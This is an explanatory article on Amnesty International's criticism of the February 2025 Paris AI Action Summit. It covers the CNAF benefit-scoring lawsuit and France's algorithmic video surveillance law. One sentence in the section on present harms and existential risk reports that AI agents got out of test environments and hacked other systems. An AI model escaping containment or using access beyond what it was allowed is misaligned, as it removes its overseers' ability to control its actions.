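# Amnesty International's criticism of the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

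## The Paris summit and what Amnesty said about it

France and India jointly chaired the AI Action Summit, an international meeting held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, criticised the summit before and during the event, and again a month after it closed. Amnesty wanted governments to use it to move towards legally binding regulation of AI. It also complained that the organisers had left too little room for people already harmed by AI systems, and it eventually called the summit a lost opportunity. Its criticism also had a longer background, as Amnesty had long opposed France's use of AI to analyse images from surveillance cameras.

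### The third summit in a series

Bletchley Park in England hosted the first of these summits in November 2023, and Seoul hosted the second in 2024. At the small Bletchley meeting, representatives of 29 governments and executives from a handful of AI companies talked mainly about catastrophic risks from AI and how to reduce them. The Paris summit drew over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries and shifted the emphasis to innovation, practical uses and economic opportunity. The name also changed, from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris.

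Risk was still on the programme. The first International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned after Bletchley, came out on 29 January 2025, in time for discussion in Paris, and the organisers added the environment and the labour market to the list of concerns. But much of the news from the summit was about money. President Emmanuel Macron announced that private investors had pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in France. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, launched a €200 billion investment initiative. The French government also announced a $400 million endowment for Current AI, a new foundation to support open datasets and tools as public goods. On the second day, many of the participating governments endorsed a non-binding text, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris declaration).

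### Amnesty's four texts

Amnesty International was founded in 1961, has its headquarters in London and counts more than ten million members and supporters. *Democracy in action*, by Amnesty International Australia, explains that the International Secretariat does most of the research, leads the campaigns and provides material to the national sections. The sections are separate organisations. Amnesty International France, for example, is a registered French association with its own president. The secretariat is supposed to keep positions consistent across the movement, and the French section presents its recommendations on AI as those of Amnesty International. It still matters which body produced each document. The French section helped start an open letter in Le Monde and wrote a press dossier, while officials of the international organisation wrote a statement of 10 February and an op-ed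 of 17 March.

Le Monde published the open letter as *L'IA telle qu'elle est développée alimente un système d'exploitation global* (2025), roughly "AI as it is being developed fuels a global system of exploitation". About a hundred organisations signed it. Mental Health Europe, in *AI as developed is fuelling a global exploitation system* (2025), named four initiators: Amnesty International France, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (a French human rights league), the campaign group VoxPublic, and a feminist association against online harassment. Anne Savinel-Barras signed as president of Amnesty's French section and Ileana Bello as director of its Italian section, but nobody signed for the International Secretariat.

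The letter's signatories reposted it on different days, but Le Monde very probably ran it on 5 February or shortly before. The European Civic Forum's English version, *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025), is dated 5 February, and the Forum was already describing the letter as published. Mental Health Europe posted its copy on 7 February. *L’intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025), dated 6 February, is a different piece in Le Monde, in which Hiatus, a coalition of more than twenty groups, urged resistance to the mass deployment of AI. The two are easy to confuse because the Ligue des droits de l'Homme backed both.

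The signatories of the Amnesty-backed letter called talk of future existential risk a decoy. They argued that AI was already doing damage, citing welfare agencies in France, Denmark and the Netherlands that profiled claimants, an Austrian employment service whose algorithm would not direct women towards IT jobs, and Kenyan workers who labelled violent material for OpenAI at under two dollars an hour. They asked for a binding framework centred on human rights and environmental justice. They also predicted that none of this would appear in the summit's official programme, which was too sweeping. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, said in her opening address that AI's current environmental trajectory was unsustainable, and Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, warned delegates that the technology could become "yet another engine of inequality".

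The French section's press dossier, Amnesty International France's *Sommet mondial pour l’action sur l’IA* (2025), carries no date. Its web address points to August 2025, but the text is plainly older. The writers describe the summit as something France "is about to host", and they open with Donald Trump's return to the US presidency, which suggests late January or early February. They set out four dangers to human rights:

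- widespread and discriminatory surveillance
- the automation of public services
- the algorithmic spread of hateful or false content
- autonomous weapons

They wrote that the summit would largely ignore these questions. They presented the matter as urgent because the heads of large American technology companies had rallied to Trump and wanted to loosen regulation, including European law. The dossier criticizes France by name only once, accusing the national family benefits agency of using a discriminatory algorithm that targets the people in the most precarious situations.

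Damini Satija issued the statement of 10 February. She directs Amnesty Tech, the organisation's technology and human rights programme, and previously worked on AI policy for the British government. In Amnesty International's *AI Action Summit must meaningfully center binding and enforceable regulation* (2025), she asked governments not to be swayed by corporate interests and rejected the idea that they must choose between innovation and regulation. She wanted rules without loopholes for police, border or security agencies, and a right to redress for people harmed by AI systems. Her specific complaints about France were about its conduct as host. The statement refers to the summit as upcoming, but the copy on Amnesty's Irish site (Amnesty International, 2025) is time-stamped 16:01 UTC, late afternoon in Paris on the first day.

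Amnesty gave its verdict on the summit as a whole on 17 March 2025 in *Paris Summit Showed That Policy Makers Ignore How AI is Harming People*, an op-ed for the Indian news site The Wire. A note at the end identifies the author only by title, as Amnesty's senior director of research and policy. Amnesty International's *Our leadership* lists Erika Guevara-Rosas in that post, so she very probably wrote the piece.

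The op-ed called the summit "a major lost opportunity" to talk honestly about the risks of AI and the damage it does to human rights. It argued that the Paris summit had replaced one distraction with another. Doomsday narratives, mostly from industry, had dominated the British and Korean summits, while the theme in Paris was "AI sovereignty", with officials promoting their own countries as the next place to invest. The op-ed said Macron had made a sales pitch and had not once acknowledged harms to human rights or the steps needed for binding regulation. It also objected to deregulation, citing US Vice President JD Vance's speech urging more of it and the European Commission's decision to drop planned AI liability rules.

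Others criticised the summit in nearly the same words for almost the opposite reason. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also called it a "missed opportunity", but he was worried about the dangers of very powerful AI, the kind of risk that the signatories in Le Monde had called a decoy. The shared disappointment is therefore weak evidence for Amnesty's explanation of what went wrong.

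None of the four texts discusses French law on AI-enabled cameras or comments on the Paris declaration. The dossier's passage on surveillance links to the French section's page opposing the use of these cameras, but Amnesty's criticism of the law appears in other documents. Three of the texts came before the declaration, and the March op-ed assesses the summit without mentioning the declaration. Amnesty does not seem to have published a separate response to it between 11 and 14 February, as searches in English and French found none.

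### Places, money and visas

Satija called the place of civil society and human rights activists in the main summit agenda "wholly inadequate". She said the organisers had not prioritised finding the resources for a real dialogue with activists, affected communities and representatives of the "global majority", a term campaigners use for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West. She also said the organisers had failed to support advocates and community representatives who needed visas to enter France.

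Satija said that people who needed help getting a visa did not receive it, and she took this as a sign that the organisers lacked "true commitment to engage in an equal dialogue". She did not accuse France of refusing visas to critics. People who cannot get a visa in time cannot attend even if they are invited, and this burden falls unevenly, since a campaigner from Brussels or Berlin needs no visa. The French government both hosted the summit and issues the visas, so it was in a better position to help than a private conference organiser would have been.

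The French section's dossier explained the complaint about money. Policymaking is slow and expensive, it argued, and local organisations, unlike companies, can seldom afford to follow it for long. The section therefore asked states to commit public funds so that these groups could take part on equal terms, and to limit the private sector's lobbying power. It also worried that if the rich countries of the North write AI regulation for everybody, under pressure from their own technology companies, the rules may suit other countries badly.

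The organisers described a much more open event. According to *Global AI governance* (2025), an open letter initiated by the French digital policy think tank Renaissance Numérique, they had said several times that they wanted the summit to be "as inclusive as possible". They had also held a public consultation beforehand, which the think tank praised. Both the English text of the Paris declaration, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, and the French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), open by listing "representatives of civil society" among the participants from over 100 countries. The gathering was broad compared with the one at Bletchley Park. Satija planned to attend on both days, and she granted that France had taken on "a significant task" in hosting the summit.

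These two accounts do not contradict each other. The organisers listed the kinds of people who came, while Satija objected to how much say some of them had. To decide between "inclusive" and "wholly inadequate", one would want to know how many of the roughly 1,000 participants came from civil society, how many of those had speaking roles, and where they were from. The opening of the declaration has no such breakdown. Satija gave no figures either, including for how many advocates had asked for help with a visa.

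The best check available is the testimony of other groups, above all Access Now, an international digital rights organisation that attended the main summit. Access Now's *AI Action Summit*, published the same week, reported that the organisers had invited only a few civil society organisations to the official event, and it singled out the shortage of groups from the global majority. Most of the partners who attended with Access Now were from the European Union. The paper also said that the summit "seemingly prioritized platforming representatives from tech companies", which made the conversation unbalanced. Access Now was not neutral, since one of its policy analysts had signed the letter in Le Monde. But it also acknowledged French leadership in convening the summit and welcomed Current AI for the weight the project gave to civil society, which makes its account of the guest list easier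 to believe.

On 5 February, five days before the opening, the think tank Renaissance Numérique wrote that civil society groups would be invited but that nobody yet knew which groups, or what part they would play. An association in Nairobi or Dhaka will struggle to raise the fare at such short notice, let alone get a visa. The think tank's letter, signed by more than 40 experts, asked for open selection procedures, a duty on officials to respond to what civil society submits, and dedicated funding. Renaissance Numérique, too, had signed the letter in Le Monde. In *AI Action Summit*, the digital rights group TEDIC reported the criticism that governments had drafted the declaration without first consulting civil society or academics. If that is right, the groups that did attend had little chance to influence the summit's main written result.

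The claim about places is fairly well supported, since someone who was there confirmed it and the late and unclear selection fits it. The claim about money is plausible, but Renaissance Numérique wrote about civil society organisations' lack of money in general, not about what the summit paid for. Satija is the only source for the claim about visas. Access Now did not mention them, although it regretted the absence of groups that would have needed them.

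Amnesty has made much the same complaint about other hosts. Before the Bletchley Park summit, it joined over a hundred organisations in asking the British government to centre its decisions on the people whose lives and jobs AI changes most, according to Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023). After the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Guevara-Rosas said in Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) that strong engagement with civil society and affected communities had been "woefully absent from the start". She now criticised the series as well as the host, saying the summits had proved "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections".

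## What "human rights first" would require of states

Before the Paris summit opened, Amnesty had set out what binding protections should contain. Amnesty International France gave the fullest list in its press dossier, presenting it as the minimum lawmakers should do. Satija made many of the same points more briefly in Amnesty International's statement of 10 February. Across the two texts, Amnesty asks states to start from people's existing rights and to give up any use of AI that they cannot reconcile with those rights.

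### Amnesty's demands

Amnesty wants duties that a court or public authority can enforce. The dossier rejects guidelines, ethical principles, codes of conduct and voluntary commitments as substitutes because they depend on companies' goodwill and interests. It also calls for laws that put human rights ahead of market harmonisation or global competitiveness. That demand is pointed in the EU, which adopted the AI Act mainly under its power to harmonise the internal market.

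Before buying a system, a state should ask whether automation is the right answer at all, what it will cost and what it will do to the environment. If the system is incompatible with human rights, Amnesty wants a prohibition. The dossier lists these uses:

- facial recognition to identify people, emotion recognition, and other surveillance based on biometrics (measurements of the body or of behaviour)
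- automated risk assessment and profiling in migration management
- predictive analysis used to stop or curb migration
- predictive policing
- social scoring

Satija's slightly different list of technologies "incompatible with our rights" includes lethal autonomous weapons and the risk-scoring algorithms that public bodies use to distribute welfare. The dossier criticises both, but neither is on its list of bans, unless "social scoring" is meant to cover welfare. So it is unclear whether Amnesty thinks a state could ever score benefit claimants acceptably.

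The French section asks states to refuse unconditional or disproportionate exemptions on military, policing or national security grounds, which leaves room for narrow exemptions. Satija said that police, border and security bodies must respect human rights standards throughout a system's life, including during research, development and testing. Under both texts, developers would therefore have to follow the rules even while a system is still in the laboratory.

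The dossier also calls for human rights due diligence, a continuing duty to look for possible abuses, at every link of the supply chain. This would cover the workers who label data abroad as well as the people on whom an agency eventually uses the product. Exported systems would need the same safeguards, and states would block exports that fail to respect rights. The letter in Le Monde, in the European Civic Forum's English version, gives as a reason that companies have sold tools made in Europe for the surveillance of Uyghurs in China.

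Finally, people should have a right to know that AI played a part in a decision, to get an explanation, and to seek a remedy in court or elsewhere. A claimant can hardly contest a score without knowing it exists, and Satija called the right to information a "prerequisite to effective remedy".

### How this differs from regulating by risk

The AI Act takes a different approach, usually called risk-based regulation. Lawmakers sort uses of AI by how much harm they could do and set rules for each level. The Act bans a few practices. It allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses on conditions such as documentation, testing and human oversight, requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most of the rest alone.

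The Act permits several of the uses on Amnesty's list. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but mostly allows it elsewhere, with conditions. It forbids predicting solely from a person's profile that they will commit a crime, but it classes other predictive tools for the police as high-risk, which means they are lawful if they meet the requirements. Border agencies may also assess the risk a traveller poses. The Act does not apply to military, defence or national security uses, and it exempts much research and testing before a product reaches the market.

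The risk-based and rights-based approaches overlap. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, obliges many public bodies to assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights, and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Human rights law, like risk-based law, often involves weighing competing interests. For example, a state may interfere with privacy if the law provides for it and the measure is necessary and proportionate. But a risk-based law places few special duties on a use until lawmakers add it to a list, while a rights-based law requires the state to justify any use that interferes with a right. Amnesty thinks no justification is good enough for some uses.

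Companies and agencies reasonably complain that the rights-based approach can leave them unsure what is lawful until a court has ruled. Amnesty's own French test case supports this complaint.

### A test case: scoring benefit claimants

In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including Amnesty International France, took France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. They object to an algorithm that helps CNAF's local branches decide whom to check. Amnesty's French section also criticised CNAF in its dossier.

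La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024), the English version of the complaint by the French digital rights group and its partners, explains how CNAF built the model. Each year, inspectors examine the files of 10,500 randomly selected claimants. For the version CNAF rolled out in 2020, statisticians compared the claimants who had been overpaid by at least €600 over six months with a control group. From 4,360 variables, they kept 41 that best distinguished the two groups. These covered the claimant's family, work, income, housing and file history.

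The calculation is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the household, each b is the weight of that fact, and a is a constant. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a higher estimated likelihood of overpayment. The odds ratio is e^b. If having no job had an odds ratio of 2 (an invented figure), it would raise a score of 0.20 to 0.33. Overpayments count whether or not the claimant meant to cheat.

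CNAF runs the calculation every month. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), it produces more than 13 million scores from data on over 32 million people, nearly half the population of France. Inspectors receive lists of high-scoring files, and when they follow one up, they may visit the claimant's home, go through papers and question the neighbours.

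The claimants mainly argue that the system uses far more personal data than its purpose requires and that it discriminates indirectly. Indirect discrimination is a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, and French law covers discrimination based on economic hardship, sex or family situation. The best evidence comes from CNAF's own statisticians, who in 2025 compared the households in the top 5% of scores with all benefit recipients. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief from early 2026, reports that people on minimum income benefit and lone parents, especially lone mothers, were over-represented in that group.

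They also rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. CNAF replies that a human decides whether to open a check, and it gave the court figures to support this. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, a December 2025 brief, repeats them: 28% of people scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 had a check within a year, 54% between 0.7 and 0.8, and 63% above 0.9. The score plainly affects who is checked, though inspectors do not follow it automatically. The figures combine different kinds of checks, so it is hard to say how much the score matters.

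CNAF made its public case in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). In January 2026 it introduced a new model, which uses 17 variables for the months before CNAF began pre-filling income declarations and 11 for the months after. The agency excluded nationality, gender, place of residence, and data on online account use and previous checks. It kept claimants' economic situation, which it considers unavoidable. It also set up an ethics committee and published the source code.

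CNAF also points out that the algorithm accounts for less than 1% of its checks. That figure is not very informative, because about 29 million of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic comparisons of data. The algorithm selected 6.5%, or roughly 160,000, of the other 2.5 million, in which an inspector examined documents or met the claimant.

CNAF makes a better defence in the court papers, in a passage that La Quadrature du Net quotes. It concedes that its targeting falls more on low-income households "by construction", but adds that selecting people at random, or by the largest payments, would only put the pressure on different people. Every method of selection burdens somebody, and benefits that depend on income and family situation leave more room for error. If poorer households do receive more overpayments, an accurate model will flag them more often, and the court then has to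 decide whether that accuracy justifies the burden.

The Défenseure des droits, France's rights ombudsperson, told the court in October 2025 that CNAF had not supplied enough information to justify the extra checks on protected groups. As quoted by La Quadrature du Net, she concluded that the agency had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination. La Quadrature du Net later overstated this conclusion by saying that she had "confirmed" discrimination. Her actual conclusion could still be enough for the claimants to win if the court accepts that the burden of proof has shifted to the agency.

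Ten more organisations have joined the case, and all 25 now want a ban on the algorithm and a referral to the EU's Court of Justice. They expected a public hearing in spring 2026. The Conseil d'État does not seem to have published a ruling by early December 2026. In November, La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate lawsuit over several thousand checks a year that CNAF's branches carry out at the request of the police. This practice relates closely to Amnesty's concern about security bodies.

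Binding law already covered this system, which is awkward for Amnesty. France has had its anti-discrimination statute since 2008, and the GDPR had applied for about two years when CNAF rolled the model out nationally. The AI Act might add little. Its high-risk list includes systems that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, whereas CNAF's algorithm picks files for inspection. Lawyers can also argue about whether a logistic regression counts as AI.

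The claimants mostly lacked information. La Quadrature du Net asked for the source code in 2022 and received parts of two outdated versions in 2023. CNAF published the code of its new model only in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says it asked again that month for the version in force when the dispute began and had received no answer when it filed its latest brief. On this evidence, a right to information that works before anyone goes to court would have helped claimants more than another general ban on discrimination.

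### Does binding law have to come first?

Amnesty argues more broadly that AI systems already violate human rights and that voluntary measures do not stop these violations, so states should put binding law ahead of promoting the technology.

The evidence for the starting point is good, though uneven. The strongest example in the dossier comes from the Netherlands, where officials looking for benefit fraud used an algorithm that discriminated by nationality. The government resigned in 2021 over the wider childcare benefits scandal. The French section says only that Denmark's welfare system risks discriminating, but it calls the French algorithm discriminatory outright, though no court seems to have ruled that it is. The Dutch case is enough to show that AI can violate rights, but one proven case doesn't show how often this happens.

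It is harder to show that voluntary measures fail. CNAF created its ethics committee, dropped sensitive variables and published its code within about fifteen months of the lawsuit. That timing suggests that legal pressure worked where an appeal to goodwill had not. But CNAF also had an administrative reason to replace the model, because it had changed how claimants declare their income. CNAF is also a public body with legal duties of its own, so its record is weak evidence of how a private company behaves under a voluntary code.

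The conclusion also requires that binding law would do better. The CNAF case only partly supports this, because the system ran for years even though the law was in place. Amnesty's best answer is that its list includes explanation, remedy and resources for affected people, so that somebody can enforce the law. Espace de droits, a website backed by Amnesty's French foundation, already gives benefit claimants tools for requesting explanations and lodging appeals. But this answer supports enforceable procedures considerably more than it supports new statutes in general.

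### The cost to innovation

Many governments and companies reply that strict rules will slow down useful technology. Satija called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false" dichotomy that technology companies promote to stifle rights-based rules.

A version of her view appears in *Human Rights Can Be the Spark of AI Innovation* (2025), a response to the summit by shirin anlen, a technologist at the human rights group WITNESS. Work on behalf of activists and journalists helped produce encrypted messaging, and speech technology first made for disabled people was later used in voice assistants. anlen also cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a strong language model with limited access to advanced chips, as an example of constraints prompting invention. These examples show that concern for rights can create demand for new products, but not that legal duties cost little to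 meet, and a shortage of chips is not much like a duty to protect claimants.

Research on the GDPR provides a more direct test, with mixed results. In the 2022 working paper *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that the regulation drove about a third of available apps out of Google's store and halved the entry of new ones. In the 2019 article *How Data Protection Regulation Affects Startup Innovation*, Nicholas Martin and colleagues found that data protection rules both constrained and stimulated innovation in young companies. Neither result applies straightforwardly to AI, and counting lost apps leaves out any harm the rules prevented, but it would still be rash to claim that binding law has no drawbacks.

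Amnesty does not need that claim, because regulation and innovation can coexist even if regulation slows innovation, and a human rights organisation can consistently accept some delay to prevent discrimination. The effect on innovation also varies a good deal from demand to demand. A ban on predictive policing would barely affect a company that writes software for hospitals. Even CNAF still thinks its model is worth using after cutting its list of variables from 41 to 17 and 11. The objection is strongest against due diligence across the whole supply chain with no general exemption for research, which would reach nearly every developer.

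### Present harms and existential risk

The signatories in Le Monde dismissed future existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, as a distraction because AI was already harming the most vulnerable people and undermining human rights. In an op-ed in The Wire, Amnesty complained of "doomsday narratives" at the earlier summits and suspected that technology bosses shape the stories policymakers hear to deflect regulation centred on human rights.

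The case for attending to future risks rests largely on irreversibility. A benefits agency can repay a claimant it has wronged, but nobody could offer redress after a catastrophe that killed or disempowered most people. If the risk is appreciable, states have to act before the harm occurs, possibly on incomplete evidence. Amnesty accepts the case for acting before harm occurs elsewhere. Its French section warned in its dossier that police forces might soon adopt autonomous weapons and threaten the right to life.

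Events in 2026 have made the charge of distraction harder to defend. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, which is far less serious than extinction but is an actual loss of control.

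It is still reasonable to suspect industry's motives. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic was circulating a bill in Congress that would have overridden some state laws, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already there. A company can believe in a danger and still prefer a mild law. That preference is a reason to examine the drafting closely, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

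In practice the two concerns compete much more for places on a summit agenda than in legislation. For example, according to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing like that of the escaped agents beyond the law's reach. Amnesty had asked governments in February 2025 to refuse exemptions of that kind. Mandatory assessment before deployment would also serve both camps. But they do not need identical laws. A rule that applies only to the most powerful models would not cover CNAF's 11-variable regression, and a right to contest a benefits decision would not help contain a dangerous model during training.

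## France's use of AI in video surveillance

Amnesty began its campaign against France's AI-assisted cameras in early 2023, when Parliament was debating a law for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in Paris. Article 10 of that law, dated 19 May 2023, allowed the experimental use of algorithmic video surveillance, in which software analyses camera images to flag predefined events. Parliament has since changed the article twice, most recently in the summer of 2026.

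### How the system works

Article 10 allows software to be used with cameras that are already lawful. The 2023 version covered images from authorised surveillance cameras and drones at sporting, recreational and cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. It also covered the events' surroundings and the public transport serving them.

A police force or transport operator first needs a permit from the prefect, the state's representative in each department. Under the 2023 law, a permit lasted up to a month and was renewable. Staff then configure the software for each camera, for example by marking an area nobody should enter or setting the number of people that counts as overcrowding on a platform. The software detects shapes that resemble people, vehicles or objects and follows them from one frame to the next. If they meet a condition the staff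 have set, the software alerts the person watching the screens, who looks at the images and decides whether to call anyone. In 2023, the services that could act on an alert were the national and municipal police, the gendarmerie, the fire service, and the security staff of the railway company SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP.

A government decree of August 2023 lists eight events that the software may look for:

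- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- too many people in one place
- the start of a fire

According to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, the law also bars the software from using biometric identification, biometric data or facial recognition, and from automatically linking the images to other personal data. The software may only signal the event it was programmed to detect. An alert cannot by itself justify a decision about an individual or a prosecution, and humans must stay in control throughout.

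### Facial recognition and the AI Act

Facial recognition, by contrast, establishes who somebody is by converting their face into a numerical template and comparing it with stored templates. Police can do this live, as the person walks past a camera, or afterwards from a recording. French police already use it afterwards, comparing images from investigations with photographs in a national file of people implicated in earlier cases. Nothing in article 10 prevents an investigator from taking a still from the same camera and running that separate search later, under the rules for that file.

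Since 2 February 2025, eight days before the Paris summit, the AI Act has banned law enforcement from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. Police may still use it to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need a national law that permits it and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The Act classifies remote biometric identification from recordings as high-risk but does not ban it. Police need approval for this method too, but they can request it up to 48 hours after they start, and they do not need it for the first identification of a suspect. The Act also prohibits them from using this method for untargeted searches with no link to an offence.

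Software that detects a fire or a crowd without identifying anyone falls under neither set of rules. It doesn't fit easily into the Act's other high-risk categories either, so the Act probably adds few duties to those in French law. If the French software really processes no biometric data, the ban on biometric surveillance that Amnesty wants wouldn't cover it.

In January 2025, the journalist consortium Investigate Europe and the French outlet Disclose reported on internal documents from the member states' negotiations over the Act. According to their reporting, France led a push for wider exemptions for police and security services, including one that would exclude national security uses from the Act altogether. The final text excludes those uses, even when a private company carries them out.

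The documents are good evidence of what France wanted, but weaker evidence that it secured the exemption alone. Several other governments supported the exemption, and the EU treaties already reserve national security to the member states. The reporting still damages the French government's claim to be a neutral host on this subject, because Amnesty's demand on security exemptions directly opposed a position France had defended in private.

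### Amnesty's case

In March 2023, before the National Assembly voted on the Olympics bill, Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, set out the main objections in a statement titled *France*. She said lawmakers had not shown the measure to be necessary and proportionate. The software would analyse everybody within range of the cameras, including people only taking the metro to a stadium. She also feared that officials, by deciding what counts as "abnormal", would discourage protest and increase discrimination against communities the police already target.

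The statement predicted that the bill would permanently expand police powers, and cited the 2012 London Olympics, after which many security measures stayed in place. Mher Hakobyan, Amnesty's adviser on AI regulation, repeated the warning after deputies approved the cameras. He added in Amnesty International's *Mass surveillance at 2024 Olympics is an 'all-out assault' on human rights* that France was undermining the AI Act while the EU was still negotiating it, and urged the European Parliament to ban remote biometric identification and categorisation in public places.

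Amnesty International France turned the campaign into a petition to the president, *La France ne doit pas devenir la championne de la surveillance*. The petition calls on France to end algorithmic video surveillance under the Olympics law and, separately, to ban biometric recognition and categorisation. It also calls on France to defend a ban on mass surveillance in the EU and to support a worldwide ban on facial recognition for identification. Because the first demand is separate from the proposed biometric ban, Amnesty can oppose the Olympic software without proving that it is biometric.

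Amnesty says that France was the first EU state to legalise such a system. That is probably right for national law, but the German state of Baden-Württemberg had already changed its police act in 2017 to allow automated analysis of behaviour on camera. Police in Mannheim have been testing it since 2018.

Amnesty was still criticising the cameras in its 2025/26 annual report. The country overview, *France*, says that the "expanded use of AI-driven video surveillance raised serious concerns". But article 10 of the Olympics law had lapsed at the end of March 2025. For the rest of that year, "expanded" better describes what the government was asking Parliament to allow than what the Olympics law permitted.

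### Is it mass surveillance?

The French government replied that the system involves no facial recognition, no identification and no automated decisions. The safeguards in article 10 support all three points, at least as a description of what the law permits. They also make some of Amnesty's language look too strong. Callamard said that millions of people "will be tracked and monitored", which most readers would take to mean that the state records where each of them went, but article 10 does not authorise such records.

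Surveillance can be indiscriminate without identifying individuals. To find one abandoned bag, the software has to process images of everyone who walks past it, suspected or not. It can examine every frame from every connected camera, while a human operator facing a wall of screens misses most of what happens on them. The term "mass surveillance" fits if it means monitoring a whole population without individual suspicion, but not if it means compiling information about identifiable people.

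More than sixty deputies challenged the Olympics law at France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews laws before they take effect. In its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the Council reasoned that the software does not change how cameras collect images, but that its systematic automated analysis can greatly increase the amount and precision of the information extracted from them. The right to privacy therefore required special safeguards.

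The Constitutional Council found safeguards in the limited purpose, the prefect's permit, the ban on biometrics and the requirement of human control. Its commentary, *Loi relative aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024*, records that it upheld article 10 subject to one reservation, that a prefect must end a permit immediately once the conditions that justified it no longer hold. The ruling is a substantial answer to Amnesty's claim that the plans were "in complete violation" of the right to privacy. It does not settle whether the software is useful enough to justify the intrusion, because the Council had no results to examine in 2023.

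Amnesty's point about who defines "abnormal" has weakened since Callamard made it. The decree listing the eight events came out five months later, and none of them is simply "suspicious behaviour". Even so, OLN (2023), a submission to the Council by a coalition of French rights groups, rightly drew attention to how designers turn behaviour into something a computer can detect. Somebody has to decide how long a bag must stand alone before it counts as abandoned, or how fast a crowd must move before the system flags it. The government can also change the list by decree without returning to Parliament.

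The evidence on discrimination is thinner. Amnesty relies mostly on evidence about facial recognition, including its own research on cameras in New York, but France's law bans that technology for this use. A 2026 amendment, also published by the Assemblée nationale, contains a more cautious argument that poorly audited systems could lead to unequal treatment even if no one intends it. That could happen if, for example, the software produced more false alerts about people who sleep in stations. Establishing this would require error rates for different groups, which neither Amnesty's statements nor the amendment's argument includes.

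The 2023 law covered sporting, recreational and cultural events, not political demonstrations, although a march past a stadium could come within range of the cameras. Amnesty gives no figure for how many people the software would deter from protesting. But people deciding whether to attend a protest cannot tell by looking at a camera what software it is running, and may reasonably assume the worst. French law requires the authorities to inform the public, with exceptions, but commuters who see a notice still have little choice about being filmed.

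### What the official evaluation found

The law required an evaluation, which the government assigned to a committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior jurist from the Conseil d'État. The committee looked mainly at how the Paris police, RATP and SNCF had used the software in 2024, and reported to the interior ministry in January 2025. It found that the software's performance varied widely with the event, the operator, and the position and quality of the cameras.

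The software was best at detecting people in forbidden areas and movement in the wrong direction. These tasks are comparatively easy because the operator can mark the boundary or permitted direction on the image in advance. The software also worked better in enclosed spaces, such as metro corridors, than outdoors. Results for crowd density were mixed because it had trouble counting people in very large crowds, where a count would be most useful. It had even more difficulty detecting crowd movements. Fires and weapons are rare at concerts and matches, so a few months of use could show little about how reliably the software detects them.

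According to French press reports on the evaluation, SNCF received 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 62% were false and only 21 were judged relevant. In the remaining 80 or so, the software had apparently detected a real object that required no action.

Each false alert takes an operator's attention away from other screens, though it does not necessarily harm anyone. The operator may glance at the screen, see a bench, and move on, and a low success rate could be acceptable for a threat as serious as a bomb. Counting alerts also does not measure how many bags the software missed. A better test would have compared teams with and without the software at the same events and measured how quickly each found real problems. The committee's work was closer to a review of operators' experience than to such an experiment.

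La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) says the committee criticised both the effectiveness and the usefulness of the technology. This is accurate but omits the tasks at which the software did reasonably well. The findings could support a narrow system for metro tunnels and restricted areas, but they provide little support for the full list of eight events. They therefore bear out Callamard's complaint that lawmakers had not proved necessity.

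### From 2025 to 2030

The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025. In February, the month of the Paris summit, deputies backed an extension to 2027 by adding it to a transport security bill. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April because it lacked even an indirect connection to the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounts in a later submission to the Council. The ruling was procedural and did not find that a longer experiment would violate anyone's rights, so the government was free to try again with a more suitable bill.

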